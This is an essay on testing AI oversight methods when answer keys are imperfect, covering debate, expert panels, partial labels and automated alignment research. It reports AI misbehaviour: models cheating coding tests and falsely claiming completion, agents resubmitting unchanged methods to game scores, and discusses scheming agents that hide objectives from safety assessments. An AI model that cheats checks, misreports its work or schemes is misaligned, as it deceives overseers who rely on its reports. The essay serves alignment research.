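Researchers can alter one step in work they believe is sound. They then know where the error is and can check whether a reviewer rejected the work for the right reason. In the faulty pencil solution, the subtraction 398 − 58 = 340 is correct and the mistake is in 7 × 24 = 158. A reviewer who objects to the subtraction would get full marks under a key that records only that the solution is wrong, but not under one that records where the error is.

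The label "sound" is less reliable than the label "flawed", because researchers know which reports they added errors to but can't be sure the others had none. Suppose they plant errors in 50 of 100 reports, and 10 of the other 50 contain an error that nobody noticed. A perfect reviewer would reject 60 reports, but 10 of those rejections would count as false alarms under the key.

Planted errors may also be easier to find than the errors that matter. People plant flaws they can think of, whereas Bowkis and colleagues expect training on human approval to leave mainly the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. The difference can be large, as with the probe that detected planted faults in code almost perfectly but did no better than chance on errors that emerged from training.

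### Results that arrive after training

For research tasks, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using problems that people solved after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends. An experimenter could give an AI agent the notes, code and meeting records of a completed project and compare how well it continues the work with how well people do. Alternatively, non-experts could use agents to work towards a result that is already known. Using weaker models with earlier cutoffs would give experimenters more projects to choose from.

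Forecasting comes closest to real judgement under uncertainty, since the answer did not exist when the model was trained. But a good forecast can be followed by an unlikely result. If a judge gives each of ten experiments a 70% chance of success and seven succeed, a yes-or-no answer key marks three forecasts wrong, even though the stated probability matched the success rate. Scoring the probabilities themselves, for example with the Brier score, is fairer but needs many cases.

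Outcomes also exist only for the choices people made. If a county closed its hospital, its accounts don't directly show what would have happened if the hospital had stayed open. Similarly, if reviewers dismissed a research idea and nobody pursued it, there is no result, so an answer key made from completed projects can't show whether the reviewers were right.

### Panels of experts

If five experts are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, the majority is right on 94%. If all five instead share false beliefs on a tenth of the questions, but each is still right on 80% overall and their other errors are independent, the majority is right on only 89%. Adding more experts who share those beliefs could not raise that above 90%.

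An experimenter who wants a cleaner key can keep only the questions on which all five agree. If their errors were independent, those labels would be right 99.9% of the time, but only a third of the questions would remain. In practice, the discarded questions would include many of the hardest ones, making the test easier for the oversight method.

Discussion is another way to reach a single label. Bowkis's group mention the Delphi method, a structured discussion among experts, as a way to improve human judgement. But agreement after discussion doesn't always mean the answer is right. In Carro's panels of similar judges, members in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. A consensus label also hides disagreements that the marking rules don't settle, like the one between Thai bar examiners over a missing citation.

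### Specialists who can only rule things out

Sometimes no expert knows the right answer, but several can each rule out some wrong ones. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness isn't a heart condition without knowing what it is. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such partial labels.

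Each question has K possible answers, and each answer belongs to one specialist's field. The experimenter picks a specialist at random and asks whether the correct answer is the one in their field. A "yes" gives an ordinary label, and a "no" rules out one option. If the AI's answer is wrong, the chance that it chose the ruled-out option is 1 in K − 1. Its accuracy on these questions can therefore be estimated as

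accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × (share of answers that a specialist ruled out)

With four options, a system that picks the ruled-out answer on 5% of questions is about 1 − 3 × 0.05 = 85% accurate.

Partial labels carry less information than ordinary ones, so it takes 1 + (K − 2)/A partial labels to match the precision of one ordinary label, where A is the system's accuracy. That is about 3.4 labels in the example, but 71 for a system that is 20% accurate on questions with 16 options. Yin and colleagues encountered this problem when they tested a model on sorting Japanese financial reports into 16 industries. Its estimated accuracy was 11% with partial labels, with a typical standard deviation of 16 points, and 19% with ordinary labels, with a standard deviation of 7. The two estimates were close, at 69% and 70%, on medical abstracts, which have fewer categories and which the model classified much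 more accurately.

They also used partial labels to guide an automatic search for better AI workflows, and the resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on science questions, mathematics and the medical abstracts. However, they generated all the labels from existing answer keys, so the simulated specialists never made the mistakes that real ones would. Suppose an experimenter asks one specialist about each of 400 four-option questions. About 100 of these specialists will be responsible for the correct answer. If 10 of them wrongly say no, 10 of the 310 exclusions will be false, and a perfect system will score 90% under the formula.

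Yin and colleagues say that neither kind of label is reliable where the boundary of the ground truth is ambiguous. An ambulance manager can rule out a hospital plan that needs more crews than exist, but no speciality qualifies anyone to rule out a plan for putting too much weight on surgery.

### Choosing questions that test a debate

A debate experiment needs a plausible wrong answer as well as a correct key, because one debater has to argue convincingly for the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues recommended QuALITY partly because each question comes with a "best distractor", a wrong answer that readers find highly plausible. Many passages in the story seem to support it, so the debater assigned to it has evidence to quote. The researchers considered MMLU and another question set, AQuA, less suitable for the models of 2024, because a persuasive proof of a wrong answer can be very hard to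 write, and the debater may concede or admit to errors in its own solution.

A clean answer key can also mislead in studies of debate. A judge may do well on a mathematics problem because the wrong side had nothing plausible to say. Michael and colleagues similarly say that some of the judges' accuracy in their own study may have come from the dishonest debater's mistakes.

Liu and colleagues chose as their innocent suspects the innocent characters with the most guilty votes from the mystery site's readers, after subtracting votes for innocence. In Carro's set, each false statement follows from a false general belief that a judge might well hold. Debaters had to argue in line with that belief throughout, since models trained to be truthful might otherwise exploit loose wording until both sides were saying the same thing. This rule makes the disagreement clearer, but people in real disputes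 often discover that they meant different things by the same words.

The judge also shouldn't already know the answer, which is why Carro's group chose obscure subjects such as mirror life.

Finally, nothing about the form of an answer should reveal whether it is right. In Carro's debates, both sides spoke at the same time, and the researchers made a second version of each debate with the speeches swapped, so 100 entries produced 200 debates. Style is harder to control. Bowkis and colleagues say that models can identify who wrote a text from clues that a human reviewer would not check. If one model writes the sound reports and another writes the flawed ones, a judge could score well by recognising the author. A simple test is to show a judge the two answers to a story question without the story or the question. If the judge picks the right answer more often than chance, something in the wording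 reveals it.

### A key that is right four times in five

Random errors in an answer key leave PGR unchanged but bring the measured accuracies closer together, so an experiment needs more data. Suppose the key for a set of yes-or-no questions is right 80% of the time. A weak supervisor, a student and a ceiling model with true accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90% will then appear to be 62%, 68% and 74% accurate. The gap between supervisor and ceiling shrinks from 20 points to 12. If each model answers its own random sample of questions, measuring the gap with the same relative precision takes about four times as many questions.

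Even a perfect system would score only 80% against this key. If a system scores well above 80% on a large test, it must be reproducing some of the key's errors, so those errors can't be random.

Errors in the key shrink the measured differences between models more when they fall on the hardest questions. Suppose the key is always right on the easy half of the questions but right only 60% of the time on the hard half, so that it is still right on 80% overall. All three models are 90% accurate on the easy half, and their accuracies on the hard half are 50%, 70% and 90%, so their overall accuracies are again 70%, 80% and 90%. Against this key they score 70%, 72% and 74%. The gap between the weakest and strongest models is now 4 points instead of 20, and the experimenter would need more than thirty times as many questions to detect it as with a perfect key. Judgement-heavy work is probably closer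 to this second case, since experts are most likely to err on the same questions that an oversight method is supposed to help with.

### When the key is a vote

Extra raters help on questions of fact because their careless errors cancel out, but on questions of values they only measure more exactly how opinion is divided. Suppose 60% of a county's residents would close the rural hospital and 40% would keep it. A majority of five randomly chosen residents would favour keeping it 32% of the time. With 101 residents, that falls to about 2%, so the larger survey almost always finds the county's majority view, but this doesn't make the 40% mistaken.

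The arithmetic of random errors doesn't apply here, because 60% is the share of people who agree with the label, not the chance that the label is right. The result also depends on whom the experimenter asks. If the residents nearest the hospital vote 70 to 30 to keep it, a system that recommends closure is right by the county's answer key but wrong by theirs, even though the facts and the system's reasoning are the same.

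People who build preference datasets often treat such disagreement as a defect. HelpSteer, for example, discarded outlying ratings. This removes careless raters, but it can also remove dissenting ones.

Evaluators can instead keep the votes and ask the system to predict how they divide. On the 60–40 question, a system that predicts 60% for closure has a squared error of zero, and one that predicts 100% has a squared error of 0.4² = 0.16. Both would be correct under a majority key. The distribution shows when a confident answer would misrepresent the people surveyed, but someone still has to decide whose votes count and what to do about the hospital.

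Expert labels have the same problem. Suppose the non-experts in a sandwiching experiment are villagers who want to keep their hospital, and the experts are health economists who would close it. A method then counts as successful if it leads the villagers to the economists' conclusion. That is reasonable for travel times and costs, which the economists know more about. But their expertise gives them no special authority on how much a village should give up for better surgery in the city, and a method that changed the villagers' minds about that might only have been persuasive.

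### Does having a key change the task?

Someone had to settle every question in these datasets before it could be labelled, so the hardest questions are missing. One objection to any such experiment is that it tests a task that is easier to check than the one researchers care about, so a success would be weak evidence about how well a method works when nobody has the answer.

Advocates of sandwiching can reply that a task only has to be hard for the supervisor. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, the non-experts had no easy way to be certain of their decisions, whatever the experts knew. A patient who can't read a scan doesn't become better at judging an AI's diagnosis just because a radiologist in the next room can read the scan. Michael and colleagues similarly argue that their story questions resemble hard scientific ones in an important way, because the source material is much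 too large to fit into the debate.

This reply is convincing when experts have knowledge that the supervisor lacks, but weaker when the experts have no shared standard either. A debate about a scan can end with a feature that any radiologist would recognise, but a debate about which research direction is most promising may end with another judgement on which experts differ. Bowkis and colleagues say that breaking such a task into parts still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how far this is true of alignment research.

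An experimenter could test part of this objection by having a panel label the questions, then comparing how much an oversight method helps on questions where the panel was unanimous and on questions where it split. A much smaller benefit on the split questions would support the objection. The comparison would have to account for the noisier answer key on those questions, because noise would make the benefit look smaller even if the method worked equally well.

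Another reply is that experimenters can write a key for uncontested values without taking sides. People disagree about hospital closures and abortion, but almost everyone agrees that an AI system asked to fill a bucket should not flood the room. If most of the values that matter for preventing disasters are like this, such a key may be enough to test whether a method prevents the worst outcomes. A county that wants advice on whether to close its hospital would still need help with contested values.

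## Alignment research as the case that matters most to the dispute

Deciding whether an AI system is safe to release takes a lot of judgement, but it depends less on contested values than deciding whether to close a hospital. People who agree that a dangerous system should not be released can still interpret the same evidence differently. Developers also hope to give much of this work to AI agents, because human alignment researchers are few and slow.

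Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute describe a plan in which each generation of agents studies the next. Agent 1 helps people gather evidence about Agent 2 and combine it into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that Agent 2 is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If that probability is high enough, developers deploy Agent 2, which starts work on Agent 3. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this plan could lead developers to release a dangerous system even if no agent sabotages the research.

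### Fuzzy tasks that people judge badly

Bowkis and colleagues call judgement-heavy tasks "fuzzy". Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people reliably recognise buses in photographs, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes a photograph show a bus. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with the hard-to-supervise tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. People are much less reliable, for instance, at deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a large one.

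Developers can't test a possibly dangerous system by putting it where it could do serious harm, so they measure substitutes, such as answers to honesty tests or signals inside the model. A safety assessment therefore depends on decisions about how much each substitute reveals about the system's behaviour after release, and how to combine the results. In most fields, later work tends to expose a bad decision of this kind, but here the released system might do serious harm first.

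Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' mistakes to be harder to find. Some will be mistakes that no person would make. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Agents can also produce more research than people have time to review properly, and some of their arguments may use concepts that people can't follow.

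The evidence Bowkis's group cite for errors in current models supports only part of their argument. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. This shows that capable models produce misleading work. But developers caught these cases, and the group accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. The earlier experiments, in which training models on approval led people to accept more wrong answers, are better evidence that reviewers can miss such errors.

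### Ten papers and one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues also describe a failure that can occur even when each paper is sound. They imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next agent isn't scheming, but all assume the same theory of what drives a model's behaviour. They give no numbers, so the ones here are invented.

Suppose a reviewer starts with a 20% probability that the agent is scheming. Each paper reports a test that a safe model always passes. If the theory is right, a scheming model passes each test half the time, independently of the others. If the theory is wrong, the tests detect nothing and a scheming model passes them all. The agent passes all ten. By Bayes' rule,

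P(scheming | ten passes) = 0.2 × L / (0.2 × L + 0.8)

where L is the chance that a scheming model would pass all ten tests.

| How the reviewer treats the theory | L | Probability of scheming |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly right | 0.5¹⁰ = 0.001 | 0.02% |
| 10% likely to be wrong, separately for each paper | 0.55¹⁰ = 0.0025 | 0.06% |
| 10% likely to be wrong, for all ten at once | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ = 0.101 | 2.5% |

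The reviewer in the second row assesses each paper correctly. With a 10% doubt about the theory, a scheming model has a 55% chance of passing any one test (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1). But the reviewer then multiplies these chances as though the theory could be wrong for one paper and right for the next, which makes the result about 40 times too low. Ninety more papers that assume the theory would only reduce the correct figure from 2.5% to 2.4%. One paper that tested the theory and raised confidence in it from 90% to 99% would reduce the figure to 0.3%.

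Some dependencies are harder to detect, because a group of papers can be dependent even when no two of them are correlated. Suppose three tests each miss a scheming model half the time, and there are four equally likely outcomes: only the first test misses it, only the second does, only the third does, or all three do. Any two tests both miss the model a quarter of the time, just as independent tests would. But all three also miss it a quarter of the time, twice as often as independent tests would.

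Bowkis's group say that existing oversight methods don't handle this problem. Debate, for instance, relies on narrowing a dispute to one step that the judge can check, but in the example of the ten papers there may be no false step to find. A critic who noticed the shared theory could help by pointing it out. The judge would then have to estimate how likely the theory is to be wrong, and with these numbers the final probability is about a quarter of that estimate. The researchers suggest borrowing from safety engineering, where people use Bayesian networks to map how pieces of evidence depend on one another. But people can only map the dependencies they know about. Relying on a few key papers would leave fewer dependencies to map, but developers would have to trust the agent that chose the papers.

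### Will skill on checkable tasks carry over?

Bowkis and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as an example of the opposing view, which is that training on a widening range of mostly checkable tasks will also make models good at tasks that nobody can check. Amodei discussed the question in February 2026 in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. According to the commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, the interviewer objected that if models need verification, they aren't general, and Amodei replied that there is already plenty of generalization. The commentary mostly agrees with him but adds that models do less well away from the kinds of task they were trained on. It also points out that more work is checkable than it seems, because larger tasks have parts that can be checked. A safety assessment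 has many such parts, including its code and statistics.

Amodei's view has some informal support. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) wrote that frontier models already seemed better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, although philosophy has no answer key.

Bowkis's group reply that success on fuzzy tasks such as writing has a simpler explanation. People can reliably tell good writing from bad, so developers can train models directly on human feedback. The same may be true of philosophy, where Carlsmith says experts often agree on what counts as good work even when they disagree about the answers. This weakens the examples as evidence of generalization, but it doesn't show that generalization fails. More convincing evidence would be a model trained mostly on checkable tasks that gets the right answer on a task where human feedback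 is known to be wrong.

They also object that developers couldn't tell whether the skill had carried over. Suppose developers train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will learn to design experiments that show whether a model is honest. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent could predict their results perfectly and still design a bad experiment, and developers couldn't detect the problem from its training score.

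Wen and colleagues argue that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let researchers tackle problems that nobody can grade by outcome. People's flawed judgements about safety evidence might then be good enough to serve as the weak labels. The inference is reasonable, but it requires a method that works in general, and the best methods of April 2026 transferred unevenly even between mathematics and code. Researchers would also have to demonstrate such a method on tasks with an answer key, so its transfer to safety judgements would remain untested.

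### Carlsmith's route through experiments

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" work, they check whether a score improved. In normal science, they rely on experiments and mathematics, and their record is fairly good. In conceptual research, such as philosophy and forecasting the distant future, they mostly have to think and argue, and their record is much weaker. He considers a safety case at least partly conceptual, because someone has to combine varied evidence into a single estimate of risk.

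He is still cautiously optimistic, partly because he is aiming for AI systems that safely match the best human alignment researchers rather than for superhuman research. He thinks people may be able to build such systems without major conceptual advances. Developers would first automate experimental work, which is easier to evaluate, and then use large numbers of automated experiments to find out how far people can trust AI systems on conceptual questions.

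Some of these experiments would study generalization directly. If people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train a model on level 1, test it on level 2 and use the result as evidence about level 3. Others would create new answer keys. For example, researchers could run a simulated society forward and check whether an oversight method helps people predict what happens in it. Carlsmith also proposes evaluating the process that produced an answer. If tools for inspecting a model showed that it was trying to be accurate, people would have some reason to trust conclusions they couldn't check.

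This plan addresses the objection about unmeasurable generalization better than the other two proposals, because it turns part of the question into experiments. But the step from level 2 to level 3 still relies on a judgement that the two levels are alike in the ways that matter. The step from physics, or from a simulated society, to a verdict on a real AI system would be larger. Carlsmith also acknowledges that alignment researchers disagree about which existing work is good, so it isn't clear whose standard "top human level" refers to. A reader of the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argued that the difficulty may be permanent, because revenue can eventually show whether capabilities research worked, whereas only fallible human judgement can evaluate alignment.

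### Ten failures with benchmarks

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues tested how well AI agents could do alignment research on problems with a clear score. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to train a small open model to behave better, working on one failure at a time. Each attempt got about half an hour of training on one GPU, and a separate program then scored the result. The agents knew which benchmarks they were optimizing but never saw the test questions.

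The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the agents closed. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which penalises neglecting any one benchmark. For instance, shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have a geometric mean of 0.4 but an ordinary average of 0.57.

| Failure | Benchmarks the agents optimized | Gap closed | Held-out benchmark |
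|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | SycophancyEval, ELEPHANT | 26% | SYCON-Bench |
| Complying with jailbreaks | HarmBench, JailbreakBench | 67% | StrongREJECT |
| Obeying injected instructions | Open-Prompt-Injection, Tensor Trust | 79% | InjecAgent |
| Power seeking | MACHIAVELLI, InstrumentalEval | 41% | Unseen MACHIAVELLI games |
| Deception | Three parts of MASK | 82% | DeceptionBench |
| Hallucination | RAGTruth, LLM-AggreFact | 40% | SummEdits |
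| Social bias | Reference letters, professional biographies, racial stereotypes | 60% | Two-person stories about new occupations |
| Privacy violation | ConfAIde, PrivaCI-Bench, PrivacyLens | 57% | PrivaCI-Bench questions on European data law |
| Reward hacking | Tests with a revealed reward, rubric tampering | 96% | MACHIAVELLI, reward against ethics |
| Concealing uncertainty | LLM-Uncertainty-Bench, stated confidence, AbstentionBench | 39% | SciQ |

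The agents' top methods beat the original model on all ten held-out benchmarks, and the methods selected for further testing also worked on larger models. They also nearly always reduced bad behaviour in Petri, an audit in which an AI system invents scenarios to provoke it. Twenty-eight safety researchers proposed methods for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal on each. But the researchers couldn't revise their proposals after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

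These improvements carried over to benchmarks the agents had not optimized, but the researchers deliberately chose ones that test the same mechanism. They distinguish a model that lies under pressure from one that follows an instruction to lie, because fixing one may not fix the other. A model that behaved well during tests to hide its objective would involve another mechanism. Optimizing a single benchmark did not produce general improvements, so part of the success came from the people who assembled several good benchmarks for each failure.

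Chen's group don't claim to have answered Bowkis's argument. They chose these failures partly because a benchmark, rather than a fallible person, decides whether a fix works, and they say the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. The agents never had to judge whether a model was safe. The study also contains a small example of correlated evidence. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance. Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, reviewed the code and confirmed the suspected cheating, so the count could omit tricks that this model tends to overlook.

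### Two questions without a benchmark

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research with no score to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data does not fit the assumptions of a model for tabular data. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate computing budget. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results.

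The authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had completed all the engineering, and the authors considered the agents' initial ideas reasonable. But the first agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The second abandoned six approaches within 14 hours and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector was possible. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". A safety assessor would make a similar leap by concluding from six negative tests that a model wasn't scheming.

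An AI reviewer had pointed out that the failure of six measures didn't show that no measure could work. The agents usually responded to such criticism by adding caveats or narrowing their claims, and never by starting on a new approach. Their own reviewer rejected every draft, but this doesn't show good judgement, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well.

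This evidence concerns judgement more directly than the benchmark results do, but it comes from only two questions, and neither was about whether a system is safe. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. A second run on the question about tables, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had most of the same faults.

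The results support Bowkis's claim that agents can judge research badly, but not the claim that their errors go undetected, because the people who graded these papers found them unconvincing. However, those graders had spent months on the same questions, while a developer assessing a new AI system would have no reviewers who already knew the answer. Kirgis's group also found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results in the final papers.

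Claude Opus 4.8 did well in Chen's study and badly in this one. Feedback may explain much of the difference, since the model received a score after each short training run in Chen's study but had to interpret written criticism here. The tasks and software also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive evidence that this model's skill on checkable tasks had not fully carried over to open-ended research. Later models may do better. In Kirgis's pilot runs, the same model without extended reasoning produced even worse papers.

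### Testing the judgement more directly

Bowkis and colleagues suggest two experiments that would test something closer to the disputed judgement. In one, an agent hides errors in a collection of research papers, and reviewers try to find them with help from other agents. This would show which planted errors each kind of review misses.

The other experiment would test whether agents can predict correlated events, and it could use elections. If polls overestimate a party in one American state, they may do so in similar states as well, so a forecaster who treats the states as independent will be too confident about the national result. The election results would show how well an agent combines evidence with shared errors. However, an agent can learn about polling errors from past elections, whereas the theory shared by ten safety papers may never have failed before, which would leave the agent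 no such record.
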